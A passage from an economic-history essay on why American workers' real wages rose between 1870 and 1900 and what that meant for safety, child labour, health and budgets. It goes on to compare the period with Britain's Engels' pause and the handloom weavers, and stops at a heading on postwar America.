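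Aldrich traces the danger to the same conditions that made American labour productive and well paid. Coal lay near the surface and was cheap, so mine owners left pillars of it to hold up the roof and used a lot of explosive. Miners worked in separate rooms where foremen could not easily supervise them, and most were paid by the ton, which gave them a reason to take risks. Railways crossed long distances with little traffic, so companies built them cheaply and installed few signals. The railways mostly carried freight, and crews had to step between moving wagons to couple them and ride on top to work the brakes.

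Employers had little financial reason to make work safer. Courts usually rejected an injury claim if the worker had known the risk, had been partly at fault or had been hurt through a fellow employee's mistake. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

The main improvement in workplace safety before 1900 was on the railways. In 1893 Congress required companies to fit automatic couplers and air brakes, which many had already begun to do because the equipment also saved labour. Between 1889 and 1901 the death rate from coupling and braking accidents fell by more than two-fifths. But deaths of train crews from other causes, such as collisions and derailments, rose by over a quarter, so their overall death rate fell by only 14 per cent. In soft-coal mines the death rate rose by 40 per cent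 in about a decade.

Sundstrom notes that workers in risky jobs often earned more than people of similar skill in safer ones. A miner's higher pay was partly compensation for the risk of being killed, so comparing only wages with Britain makes American miners and railwaymen seem better off than they were.

### Children at work

The 1900 census counted about 1.75 million working children aged 10 to 15. A newspaper summary of the census bulletin, preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, lists 1,054,000 of them as farm labourers and 138,000 as servants and waiters. Factories and mines employed a conspicuous minority. In the South, 25,000 of the nearly 100,000 textile workers were under 16. A Bureau of Labor Statistics history of child labour describes boys in the coalfields who sat in the dark all day to open ventilation doors for coal cars, or picked slate out of moving coal.

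The best estimate is that child labour fell by about a fifth between 1880 and 1900, for both boys and girls, although the published census returns show a rise. In those returns, one child in eight was at work in 1870 and more than one in six in 1900, which reformers at the time took as proof of a growing evil. The economic historians Susan Carter and Richard Sutch later re-examined the 1880 returns and raised the number of working children. Whaples, in *Child Labor in the United States* (2005), uses their revised figures, which put 32.5 per cent of boys and 12.2 per cent of girls aged 10 to 15 at work in 1880. By 1900 the rate for boys was 26.1 per cent. Whaples gives 6.4 per cent for girls in that year, which is too low to fit the census total. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, in an account of a 1903 march by Philadelphia mill children, gives 10 per cent, which does fit.

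The decline in child labor is consistent with the rise in adult wages, and most economic historians think the two are connected. As parents earned more, they could afford to do without their children's pay. Child labor laws were weak at the time, and Carolyn Moehling found that employment of 13-year-olds fell about as much whether or not a new age limit applied to them.

Children's earnings still mattered a great deal to poor families. In the Commissioner of Labor's survey of industrial households in 1889–90, the father's income peaked in his thirties, but the family's spending peaked in his fifties, when his older children were earning wages. Families moved to cotton towns because there was plenty of work for children, yet Whaples reports that this did little to raise their total earnings. Textile workers' children left school about three years earlier than other children, and families in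 these towns could maintain their income only because their children gave up schooling for work.

### Height and length of life

Historians use adult height as a measure of living standards because it requires no price data and depends partly on how much a person ate as a child and how much of that food went to fighting disease. *Long-Term Trends in Health, Welfare, and Economic Growth in the United States* (Costa and Steckel, 1997) gives the average height of native-born men as about 173 centimetres for those born around 1830 and about 169 for those born around 1890. If these figures are right, American men became shorter while the country became much richer, and heights recovered only among men born after 1900.

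Nineteenth-century height data are open to doubt because most of them come from soldiers, many of whom were volunteers. Suppose that farmers' sons average 68 inches and labourers' sons 66, and that the army recruits equal numbers of each, so that its average is 67 inches. Then civilian wages rise, more farmers' sons stay at home, and labourers' sons make up three-quarters of recruits. The average drops to 66.5 inches although nobody has become shorter. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2015), in *Sample-selection biases and the "industrialization puzzle"*, argued that changes of this kind could account for the apparent decline in height between the 1830s and the 1890s.

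Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tested the objection by linking soldiers to their census records, estimating which kinds of men were likely to enlist, and correcting the average height for those who did not. The correction changed the trend, so the critics were right that selection mattered, but height still fell by 0.64 inches (1.6 centimetres) among men born between 1832 and 1860. Komlos and A'Hearn, in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, also argue that the decline before the Civil War was real.

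That result concerns people who were children before 1870, and it means that many of the workers in Long's payrolls had been badly fed or often ill when young. The direct evidence for the Gilded Age is the heights of men born between 1870 and 1900, which Zimran's correction does not cover. The safest reading is that heights show no sign of the improvement one might expect from a two-thirds rise in real wages, and that a further decline is possible but unproven.

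Life expectancy gives a more favourable picture. The demographer Michael Haines estimated that life expectancy at birth among white Americans rose from about 45 years in 1870 to about 52 in 1900, despite a dip to around 40 in 1880. For Black Americans it was only about 42 in 1900. The 1880 dip may partly reflect poor data, but Steckel notes that epidemics often caused sudden setbacks to health in the past. Geloso tried to convert the overall gain in life expectancy into income.

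Workers also gave up part of this gain when they moved to town. Around 1900, white men in cities could expect to live roughly ten years less than those in the countryside, mainly because infections spread through crowded housing, dirty water and bad milk. Some of the higher pay in cities compensated for this, just as some of miners' pay compensated for the risk of explosions.

Clean water came late. Many cities had built waterworks by the 1880s, but often piped untreated river water to homes and emptied sewers into the same rivers. Filtration spread from the 1890s, and in 1908 Jersey City became the first large American city to chlorinate its water regularly. Alsan and Goldin (2019), in *Watersheds in Child Mortality*, found that safe water and sewerage together accounted for about a third of the fall in child mortality around Boston between 1880 and 1920. Each was much more effective alongside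 the other, since clean water gives limited protection to a family living beside an open cesspool.

Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in big-city death rates in the early twentieth century, but Anderson and colleagues later re-examined the evidence and found a much smaller effect. Either way, most city workers got treated water after 1900, too late to improve the childhoods of people born in the 1870s and 1880s.

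### Household budgets and new goods

The Commissioner of Labor's survey, taken between 1888 and 1891, covered families in the iron, steel, coal, glass and textile industries. Families of ordinary size spent about 41 per cent of their budget on food and about 15 per cent each on rent and clothing. Most of the rest went on fuel, lighting, furniture, insurance, medicine, drink and amusements. Because the fathers had industrial work, these families were better off than many labourers' and sharecroppers' families.

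With such a budget, ten idle weeks in a fifty-week working year cost more than the annual rent. A family that managed to save 5 per cent of its income would need four years to cover the lost wages. Some workers bought insurance or got it through a union or fraternal lodge, but most families had to rely on savings, credit at the shop, or the wages of a wife or child.

Price indexes may understate how much these budgets improved. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the indexes leave out most of the benefit of new goods. Suppose a family would pay up to $10 a year for the time that a sewing machine saves, and the machine costs $4 a year to own. Buying it makes the family $6 a year better off. A statistician who adds sewing machines to the index starts from the $4 price and records only later changes in it, so the $6 never appears in real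 wages. The omitted benefit is greatest for goods such as running water and electric light, which replaced hours of carrying buckets and cleaning lamps.

Gordon's argument is sound, but how much it matters for workers before 1900 depends on which goods they had. Kerosene lamps, iron stoves, factory-made clothes, tinned food and sewing machines had reached many working-class homes by then, but running water and electricity mostly had not. According to Lebergott, "only a handful" of workers in 1900 earned enough to have piped water, hot water, indoor toilets or electricity. That is too strong for some cities, since a quarter of Boston's tenants had a bathroom in 1891. Electricity was rare, however, and even in factories it supplied less than 5 per cent of the power. The largest hidden gains that Gordon describes therefore came to working families between 1900 and 1940.

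### Which measures agree with the wage record

Living standards tracked rising wages most closely in things a household could decide for itself. With more money, parents could keep a son at school, buy a stove or a ready-made coat, and eventually accept a slightly shorter working day. Life expectancy also rose, but less steadily, and the rise depended less on what families spent.

Heights, accidents and unemployment do not follow the wage series. Higher pay did not let a miner make his mine's roof safer, or a weaver filter her city's river water or keep her mill open through a slump. These improvements required action by employers, city governments or Congress, and apart from the railway equipment law of 1893, most of the effective measures came after 1900. The wage record is a reasonable guide to what a family could buy in a year of steady work, but a much weaker guide to how often such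 years came or how healthy the family was.

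## Why did wages rise when unions were weak and immigration was heavy?

Real wages rose between 1870 and 1900 mainly because output per worker rose and employers competed for labour. Factories gave each worker more machinery and divided the work more finely, which made additional workers more valuable to employers. Immigration slowed the rise but did not stop it. Unions and strikes changed how some firms divided their income between owners and workers, but they involved too few people to explain a rise of about two-thirds in average pay.

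### More capital per worker

An employer will pay a worker no more than the worker adds to the firm's income. In a machine shop with ten lathes and ten machinists, an eleventh man would have to wait for a free lathe, so he would add little and the owner would offer him little. If the owner buys five more lathes, the eleventh man gets his own and adds much more. When many shops expand like this, they bid against each other for machinists, and pay rises even for men whose work hasn't changed.

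Economists often represent this with the formula

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6,

where K is capital, L is the number of workers, and A stands for everything else that affects productivity, such as technology and organisation. The exponents fit an economy in which labour receives 60 per cent of income, as Budd estimated for both 1870 and 1900. The output added by one more worker is then proportional to A × (K ÷ L)^0.4. Doubling capital per worker multiplies it by 2^0.4, or 1.32, if nothing else changes.

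Long found that capital per wage earner in manufacturing doubled, and almost all of the increase came in the 1880s, which was also the best decade for real wages. The formula predicts a 32 per cent rise in pay for that decade, and Long measured 25 per cent. Since the number of wage earners grew by 265 per cent between 1860 and 1890, total capital must have grown about sevenfold in that period, after adjusting for prices.

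Capital probably contributed less than 32 per cent, because the 1880 census seems to have missed items such as half-finished goods. The totals also include cash and unpaid customer accounts, which raise a machinist's output less than a lathe does. If capital per worker rose by half instead of doubling, the formula predicts an 18 per cent rise in pay, which is still most of the actual increase.

The 1870s are harder to explain this way. By Long's figures, capital per wage earner was no higher in 1880 than in 1860, yet real wages rose by 19 per cent in the 1870s. Either the census missed a growing amount of capital, or productivity rose for other reasons. Long warned against relying too heavily on the quantity of capital, because its quality and use also matter. He cited the historian Victor Clark, who regarded the years from 1873 to 1893 as a golden age of American industry, with notable improvements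 in steelmaking and railways.

Rising wages can also cause capital deepening. *American Exceptionalism as a Problem in Global History* (Allen 2013) compares labourers' wages with the cost of using capital, calculated from interest rates, depreciation, and the prices of construction labour and materials. Wages rose relative to this cost between 1860 and 1900 in the United States and Britain, so employers had a growing incentive to buy machinery instead of hiring. Some of the new capital was therefore a response to higher pay, although once installed it would have raised pay further.

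### Machines and tasks

The lathe example assumes that machines make workers more useful, but a machine can also replace them. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for this by treating production as a list of tasks, each of which an employer gives to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, the firm needs less labour for each unit of output, which is the *displacement effect*. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so the firm sells more and its customers have money left to spend on other things. The resulting increase in demand for labour is the *productivity effect*. Technology can also create *new tasks* for people, such as tending a boiler.

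Suppose a town buys 1,000 pairs of shoes a year and each pair takes 14 hours to make by hand, for a total of 14,000 hours. If a factory cuts the time to 2 hours a pair, the same shoes take only 2,000 hours. Sales would have to pass 7,000 pairs for shoemaking to require more labour than it did by hand. If sales reach only 4,000 pairs, shoemaking takes 8,000 hours, and any further demand for labour has to come from other industries where people spend what they save on shoes.

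The best evidence on how machines changed tasks in this period comes from an investigation called *Hand and Machine Labor*, which Congress ordered in 1894 and Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, published in 1899. For each of 626 manufactured products, his agents recorded every step in making a fixed quantity by old hand methods and by the most modern factory methods. They noted who did each step, with what tools, and how long it took. Factory figures came from the books and payrolls of working firms, mostly in the 1890s. Hand production had died out in many trades, so for about three-quarters of the products the agents relied on people who had once done the work or on old records, including one set of figures from 1813.

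The results filled nearly 1,600 pages, and Wright admitted that his staff could not add them up. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, digitized the tables and compared the two methods task by task. Making 100 pairs of men's laced shoes took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in the factory, 80 of them using steam power. A hand shoemaker spent 54 minutes per pair carving wooden models of the customer's feet. The factory bought models in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs, but it needed workers to stoke the boiler, stamp sizes on the shoes and pack them in boxes.

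On average, the factory method needed about a seventh of the labour time. The table shows how the tasks changed, averaged over 610 products.

| | Share of hand tasks | Share of hand time | Share of factory tasks | Share of factory time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in hand production | 4.4% | 3.0% | – | – |
| One hand task matching one factory task | 67.3% | 60.4% | 45.8% | 56.3% |
| Split, merged or rearranged | 28.2% | 36.7% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
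| Only in factory production | – | – | 33.4% | 15.8% |

Few hand tasks disappeared altogether, and a third of factory tasks were new. Atack and colleagues point out that new tasks took a share of working time five times as large as the tasks that disappeared, 15.8 against 3.0 per cent, and conclude that new tasks increased the demand for labour on balance. However, the two percentages have different bases. If a product took 100 hours by hand, the lost tasks accounted for 3 of them. The factory needed only about 14 hours in all, so its new tasks took

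0.158 × 14 = 2.2 hours.

For a given quantity of goods, the new tasks therefore used slightly less labour than the lost ones. Both figures are averages over very different products, so the difference between 2.2 and 3 hours means little. But the new tasks clearly did not replace the 86 hours the factory saved.

The demand for labour must have come from the growth of output. *Hand and Machine Labor* has no data on prices or sales, so it cannot show this directly. But manufacturing employment more than doubled between 1870 and 1900 even as each product took less time to make, so output must have grown much faster than labour productivity. Railways helped by giving factories a national market, and a growing population needed more goods.

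*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) attributes only a quarter to a third of the time factories saved over hand production to powered machinery. Steam greatly sped up the tasks that used it, but about half of factory operations used no power, and workers did those faster too. Much of the remaining savings came from the division of labour and production in large batches. The typical hand worker did two of the listed tasks, while the typical factory worker did one, and people become very quick at a task they repeat all day.

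A firm that rearranges its work so that each person does one job can raise output per worker without much new capital. In the formula above, this increases A while K ÷ L stays the same. Such changes may help to explain the 1870s.

The finer division of labour also reduced the need for craft skills. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) finds that less-skilled workers took over a larger share of the time in about 36 per cent of factory operations. It attributes only 16 per cent of this de-skilling to powered machinery and considerably more to the division of labour. It also cites census research by Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo, who found that skilled manual workers' share of manufacturing jobs fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910.

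The average wage rose despite the loss of craft work, perhaps because many of the new factory hands came from work that paid even less. An artisan who lost his trade could still be worse off. Long doubted claims that factories had diluted skills, since most new workers had been unskilled or semi-skilled farm labourers in America or abroad, and skilled workers had probably never been a large share of the workforce.

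*Hand and Machine Labor* is much better evidence on how factories saved labour than on how fast they did so. It does not measure productivity growth between 1870 and 1900. Wright's agents chose the best factories and the most old-fashioned workshops, and the sample of products was not representative. The hand methods dated, on average, from about thirty years before the factory methods, but many had changed little since 1800. Atack and colleagues calculate that the labour saving is equivalent to productivity growth of about 1.8 per cent a year over the whole century, somewhat faster than their rough estimate of 1.5 per cent for actual growth in manufacturing.

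### Western land and cheaper food

A traditional explanation for high American wages is that workers could leave for the West. If a labourer could earn $400 a year on his own farm, an eastern mill would have to offer about as much to keep him. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk made this argument in 1962, adding that expensive labour led American manufacturers to look for labour-saving machines.

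Allen disagrees that farm incomes on the frontier set the wages of unskilled workers in eastern cities. He compared labourers' real wages in Philadelphia and Massachusetts with those in London and Lancashire, and found that the American and British series did not diverge for long. Many migrants came from Britain and Ireland until the end of the century, when large numbers began to arrive from southern and eastern Europe. Someone deciding whether to cross the Atlantic compared American pay with what he could earn in Lancashire or London. American employers had to pay enough to attract him, and once they did, more migrants arrived and kept the wage gap from growing. On this view, American wages were high because British wages were already fairly high and migrants wanted higher pay in return for moving.

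Allen's statistical tests support a shared labour market more strongly than the claim that wages were set in Britain. He tested whether past wages in one country helped to predict later wages in the other, and found that the direction of prediction switched back and forth. If wages had been set in Britain alone, British wages should have led consistently.

In Allen's account, abundant land allowed the United States to export so much food, cotton and timber that demand for labour pushed up money wages throughout the economy. This helps to explain how the country could take in millions of people while paying them more than they had earned at home. It explains less well why wages kept rising after 1870, when the frontier was filling up. On Geloso's figures, hired farmhands' real pay grew by only 17 per cent in thirty years. Independent farmers did better, but a mill hand needed savings to become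 one. In Long's view, farming mainly held industrial wages back, because changes in agriculture were pushing people off the land and factories could recruit them without offering much higher pay.

Allen also shows that average factory pay can mislead when comparing countries. In the 1860s, male labourers earned roughly $1.50 a day in the United States and $1.00 in Britain, but the gap in average factory pay also reflected the larger number of women and children in British factories. He attributes this difference in the workforce mainly to American schooling. In 1880, 90 per cent of school-age American children were enrolled, compared with 55 per cent in England and Wales. Allen suggests that American firms, with fewer children to hire, had more reason to invent automatic controls that made adult workers more productive.

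Railways raised real wages in the cities by lowering the cost of moving grain. If wheat sells for 60 cents a bushel in Nebraska and costs 50 cents to ship east, it reaches New York at $1.10. If the freight charge falls to 20 cents, the farmer can get 70 cents while the New York miller pays 90. Cheaper freight is a productivity gain because railway workers move more grain per hour.

Cheaper wheat had a limited effect on living costs, because families bought it as flour and bread. Allen found little difference in the cost of living between England and the eastern United States, even though America exported wheat to England. High American wages offset the cheaper grain by making milling, local transport and shopkeeping more expensive.

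Even on a generous assumption, cheaper food would account for only about a quarter of the rise in real pay between 1870 and 1900. Industrial families spent about 41 per cent of their budgets on food around 1890. If all food had become a third cheaper relative to everything else, with money wages unchanged, their cost of living would have fallen by 14 per cent and their real pay would have risen by 16 per cent.

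Trade in grain may have helped British workers more than American ones. British workers got cheaper bread, while American exports increased the demand for land more than for labour. *Mass Migration, Commodity Market Integration and Real Wage Convergence* (1993) uses economic models of the two countries and attributes the narrowing of their wage gap from 1870 to 1910 mainly to converging commodity prices.

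### How far immigration held wages down

Immigration has the opposite effect to capital deepening. If the number of machinists grows and the number of lathes does not, each additional machinist adds less to output. About a fifth of the American labour force was foreign-born between 1860 and 1890. The labour force grew by 120 per cent over that period, so keeping this share constant required millions of new arrivals.

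Taylor and Williamson (1994), in *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration*, estimated what wages in 17 countries would have been in 1910 if nobody had migrated after 1870. They used the relationship

change in wages = change in number of workers ÷ elasticity of labour demand,

with both changes in per cent. The elasticity is a negative number for how strongly employers' demand for workers responds to the wage. They concluded that migration could account for a very large share of the narrowing of wage gaps between countries, by raising pay where people left and lowering it where they arrived.

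The production formula from earlier gives an idea of the size of the effect in the United States. It implies an elasticity of −2.5, so 1 per cent more workers lower the wage by 0.4 per cent if capital and land stay the same. Suppose the labour force in 1900 had been a fifth smaller, as if all the foreign-born had stayed away. Wages would have been higher by a factor of

0.8^−0.4 = 1.09.

Without immigration after 1870, real pay would have risen by about 83 per cent between 1870 and 1900 instead of 67. This estimate is rough, because the calculation removes some people who had come before 1870 and includes the American-born children of later immigrants. It suggests that immigration noticeably reduced the growth in real pay, but that most of the potential gain still occurred.

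The effect could well have been smaller, because capital did not stay the same. Taylor and Williamson warn that their method may exaggerate the impact of migration for this reason. European investors sent money to the countries where migrants went, and a larger workforce made it more profitable to build factories there. In the formula, wages would not fall at all if capital and land grew in proportion to the number of workers. Land could not keep pace with the workforce, but the capital stock grew very fast. Allen puts it at about 25 per cent larger than Britain's in 1870 and almost four times as large in 1910.

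The effect of immigration on wages also depended heavily on which jobs immigrants took. Hatton and Williamson (1995), in *The Impact of Immigration on American Labor Markets Prior to the Quotas*, distinguish between immigrants who enter occupations where jobs are growing quickly and those who displace natives where jobs are growing slowly. An Irish labourer who helped build a new mill in a growing town might create work for an American-born foreman, whereas one who joined a declining trade would compete with the workers already there.

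Studies of slightly later years cast doubt on the idea that immigrants generally harmed native workers. A Cato Institute research brief reports that natives in American cities that received more immigrants after 1910 had higher employment and moved into better-paid occupations. Lacking comprehensive wage data, the brief uses the typical income of each occupation. Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues found that after Congress imposed strict quotas in the 1920s, American-born workers in the areas that lost the most immigrants did not gain compared with those elsewhere.

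But comparisons between places can miss an effect on the whole country. In the cities that Abramitzky and colleagues studied, workers from other parts of the United States, Mexico and Canada replaced the missing Europeans. If losing immigrants raises wages in Boston and people then move there from Ohio, wages will rise a little in both places, and comparing the two will show no effect. These studies are good evidence that immigration did not ruin particular local workers, but weaker evidence of its effect on the national wage.

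Rees and Jacobs added that immigration slowed the growth of measured productivity as well as wages. When less experienced workers arrive, average output falls along with average pay, even if nobody becomes less productive. Immigration can therefore lower the average wage without reducing workers' share of output. Rees and Jacobs accepted that some employers took advantage of immigrants' ignorance to underpay them, but doubted that this could make wages diverge from productivity across much of the economy.

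Immigrants also needed housing. Rees and Jacobs found that rents rose sharply when heavy immigration resumed after 1900, and real wages in several industries stayed below earlier peaks for years. Higher rents reduce real wages even if nominal wages stay the same.

### Unions and competition between employers

Few workers belonged to unions. Long puts union members at perhaps 14 per cent of industrial workers in the early 1870s, 7.5 per cent in 1880 and 8.7 per cent in 1890. Membership surged briefly in the mid-1880s, when the Knights of Labor grew rapidly. Union members usually made up 1 or 2 per cent of all workers, including those on farms.

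Even if 8.7 per cent of industrial workers earned 20 per cent more because of their union, average industrial pay would have been only 1.7 per cent higher. Unions might have had a wider effect if other employers raised pay to keep them out. Long compared wage gains in the 1880s between labourers and the skilled trades, where unions were strongest. He found no significant difference, though he called his analysis sketchy. Bricklayers in large cities gained much more than labourers between 1870 and 1890, but the factory data do not show the same pattern.

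Competition between employers can raise pay without unions, since a mill has to offer roughly what its workers could earn elsewhere. The economic historian Price Fishback found that workers in the early 1900s changed jobs more often than modern workers do, and argued that this limited employers' power over them. Rees and Jacobs's figures for 1890 to 1914 fit this account. Real hourly earnings rose in all 14 industries they studied, and industries that hired many more workers did not raise pay significantly faster than the others. Apparently, growing industries could recruit from the rest of the economy at close to the going wage, which stagnant industries also had to pay to keep their workers.

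Competition was far from perfect. Wages differed widely between regions, and many employers recruited through their workers' friends and relatives, so outsiders might never hear of a vacancy. The question is how much these obstacles mattered compared with the general demand for labour.

### Did more productive firms pay more?

Naidu and Yuchtman (2016), in *Labor Market Institutions in the Gilded Age of American Economic History*, tested for *rent sharing*, where more productive firms pay more than other firms for similar workers. This would not happen under perfect competition, because if every carpenter in town can get $2 a day, a firm with an unusually profitable product has no need to offer $2.20.

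In a study of firm records from the manufacturing censuses of 1850 to 1880, a firm with 10 per cent more value added per worker paid wages about 2.4 per cent higher than other firms in the same place, industry and year. Most of the firms studied were small and rural, with 11 workers on average.

That comparison does not prove rent sharing, because a firm with better workers would have both higher output and higher wages. Naidu and Yuchtman therefore used the price of each firm's main product as an *instrument*, a variable that affects productivity in money terms but should not affect wages in any other way. If the price of flour rises, a miller's value added per worker rises even though his workers are no more skilled. If their pay also rises compared with that of other workers in town, the miller is probably sharing the extra revenue with them.

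With this method, the elasticity of pay with respect to value added per worker was 0.147. In *Back to the future* (2016), a short article on the same research, Naidu and Yuchtman note that this is very close to estimates for modern firms. The average firm in their sample had value added of $755 per worker and paid $26.78 a month, or about $321 for a full year. A firm with twice the value added, $1,510, would pay

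$321 × 2^0.147 = $355.

Its workers would receive $34 more a year, less than 5 cents of each additional dollar they brought in.

The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.074 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.29. The data on product prices also stop in 1870, so the estimate describes firms just before the Gilded Age. More fundamentally, a firm may get a higher price because it makes better goods, which could require more skilled workers. Naidu and Yuchtman assume that each firm takes its price from the market, but they could not restrict this test to firms in the same industry, place and year, because that would have left almost no variation in prices.

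Even if the figure is right, rent sharing can explain only a small part of the rise in wages. The figure measures how much more a firm pays when it does better than other employers in the same local labour market. If this had been the only link between productivity and pay, the 65 per cent rise in national output per worker between 1870 and 1900 would have raised wages by about 8 per cent (1.65^0.147 ≈ 1.08). The rest of the increase must have come from a rise in the going wage that all firms faced.

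Naidu and Yuchtman also estimated how much power employers had to hold that wage down. Firms with higher value added hired more workers as well as paying more. Comparing the two responses suggests that a firm offering 1 per cent more would attract 2.8 per cent more workers. An employer in this position may prefer not to expand, because a better offer to new workers means a raise for the existing ones too. By the standard formula,

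wage ÷ value of an extra worker's output = 2.8 ÷ (1 + 2.8) = 74 per cent.

Naidu and Yuchtman give a figure of about 65 per cent, apparently from a cruder approximation. Either figure implies that workers got considerably less than they would have under perfect competition. But if employers keep a constant 26 per cent, wages still grow as fast as productivity. Employers' power to hold down pay slows wage growth only if that power increases.

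### Strikes

Strikes became more common and more violent in the late nineteenth century. Naidu and Yuchtman compared wages at firms in the Weeks returns from the 1880 census. Firms that had experienced a major strike paid about 6 per cent more than firms that had not, after allowing for industry, state, year and the make-up of the workforce. Workers may have chosen to strike at firms that already paid well, so the strikes did not necessarily cause the difference.

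Long had used the same returns to argue that strikes achieved little. Of 462 firms that supplied wage data, 169 said they had never had a strike or lockout, 58 said they rarely did, and half gave no answer. Only three conceded that their workers had ever gained from one. Employers had reason not to admit defeat, so their answers probably understate what strikes achieved. They are still good evidence that most firms' wages rose in the 1870s without frequent strikes.

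The success of a strike depended largely on whether the employer could hire replacements. Using federal reports on strikes in the 1880s and 1890s, Naidu and Yuchtman found that strikes failed more often, and led to smaller wage gains, when employers brought in more new workers. Skilled men were much harder to replace than labourers, and strikers often used pickets, threats or violence to keep replacements out. At the Homestead steelworks near Pittsburgh in 1892, only 750 of the 3,800 workers belonged to the union, but it persuaded the others to join the strike. The strike committee organised 4,000 men into three eight-hour watches to guard the plant.

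Employers responded with private guards and often had the government's help. Between 1877 and 1892, states called out their militias 112 times, 33 of them for labour unrest, more than for any other cause. States with more strikers also spent more on their militias. Judges accepted that workers could join unions and leave their jobs together, but treated as illegal many of the tactics that made strikes effective. They increasingly issued *injunctions*, court orders that could forbid picketing or require strikers to return to work.

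It is unclear how much injunctions affected wages before 1900. Naidu and Yuchtman found 586 reported cases between 1877 and 1930, with the number rising steadily from the mid-1880s and peaking sharply in the early twentieth century. Many more cases never reached the legal databases they searched. Janet Currie and Joseph Ferrie studied strikes from 1881 to 1894 and found that injunctions had no significant effect on the strikes' outcomes, but their measure was crude because it recorded only whether a court had previously upheld an injunction in the same state.

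The threat of a strike could also protect wages during a slump. The economist Christopher Hanes found that industries with more strikes in the early 1880s were less likely to cut pay in the downturn of 1893. By keeping pay up while output fell, strikes may have contributed to the temporary rise in labour's share during the 1890s, though they had little effect on real wage growth over the thirty years.

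## When else has growth reached workers, and when has it not?

British workers gained little from growth between 1780 and 1840, whereas most American workers' pay nearly doubled between 1948 and 1973. In both periods, pay grew about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than output per worker. The main difference was that output per worker grew nearly five times as fast in postwar America as in early industrial Britain. Since 1980, American pay has risen slowly and fallen well behind output.

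### Engels' pause in Britain

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) gave that name to the decades of the British Industrial Revolution when output per worker rose but real wages barely did. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

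Wages did worst between 1800 and 1830, when they did not grow. Capital owners' share of national income doubled from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the 1850s, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 to over 20 per cent. Labour's share fell from about 60 to 50 per cent, and the rest of capital's gain came from landowners' share.

Allen attributes stagnant pay to a shortage of capital. Suppose 100 workers run 100 machines, and an improvement lets each worker run two. Until the owners buy more machines, they need only 50 workers, so 100 workers compete for 50 jobs and pay stagnates. Once there are 200 machines, the owners need all 100 workers again. Output has doubled, and competition for workers can raise pay.

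This explanation works only if machines and workers are poor substitutes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. Allen puts it at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810. The formula that explained American wages by capital per worker has an elasticity of 1, so labour's share stays the same however scarce capital is. Allen's figure is low partly because so much investment went into housing and other town building, and each new urban job required a roughly fixed amount of it.

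The new capital had to come from property owners, because workers on average saved nothing. Allen found that capitalists saved about a fifth of their income and landowners about a seventh:

investment share = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share.

With rounded versions of his income shares, this gives

0.196 × 20 + 0.138 × 20 = 6.7 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century,

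0.196 × 40 + 0.138 × 10 = 9.2 per cent in the mid-nineteenth.

Actual investment rose more, from about 6 per cent in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s, when railway building added to it. By about 1850 capital had caught up, and wages began to grow with output. In this account, high profits paid for the machines that later raised wages. The United States after 1870 could also draw on European savings, which may be one reason it avoided a similar pause.

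Population growth made the shortage worse. When Allen ran his model without it, the pause disappeared, because owners no longer had to equip so many new workers. But the British population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages did keep up, and the American labour force more than doubled between 1870 and 1900. A growing workforce seems to hold down wages only when capital doesn't grow as fast.

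Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain until 1846. Allen considers these secondary because his model reproduces the timing of the pause without them. The test is fair but not severe, because he fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so only the path between those dates could have proved him wrong.

Food prices may well have mattered more than Allen allows. His earlier paper, *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, estimated that output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated. If the same price index had applied to both pay and output, labour's share of income would have fallen by 27 per cent. At current prices it fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841, a drop of only a tenth. Well over half of the gap between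 output per worker and real wages therefore seems to come from consumer prices rising relative to the prices of what workers made, or from inconsistencies in the data.

Historians also disagree about the wages themselves. Allen relies on a series by Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark, using a different price index, found faster wage growth. He also found slower output growth, and concluded that workers gained more than capitalists did. Allen replies that even Clark's wages show a milder pause, so Clark's conclusion depends on his output figures. Clark based part of his estimate of income in 1801 on rents for new leases. During wartime inflation, new tenants paid more than those on old leases, so this method overstates income in 1801 and understates later growth. This is a strong objection. The evidence that a pause occurred is therefore better than the evidence for exactly how deep it was.

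### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers suffered far more than the average worker. Their trade had first boomed because spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers. In 1806 they earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers, but by 1820 they earned 25 per cent less. Their real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling, according to MIT's summary of research by economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who see the case as a warning about AI.

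The timing suggests that the power loom, which the summary gives as the cause, was not the only one. In 1820 there were still twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers, and the number of weavers did not fall until the 1830s. The high pay of earlier years may have attracted too many people to the trade.

Many weavers disliked the discipline and bad conditions of factory work, and few jobs were open to them anyway. Cotton factories did not hire on a large scale until the 1820s, machines had already taken over spinning, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that some weavers survived by working 18-hour days. HeKishtainy also argues that new kinds of work, such as engineering and operating telephones, helped raise wages from the second half of the century. An American shoemaker who lost his craft in the 1880s at least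 lived in a country where manufacturing employment was growing quickly.

### The United States after the Second World War

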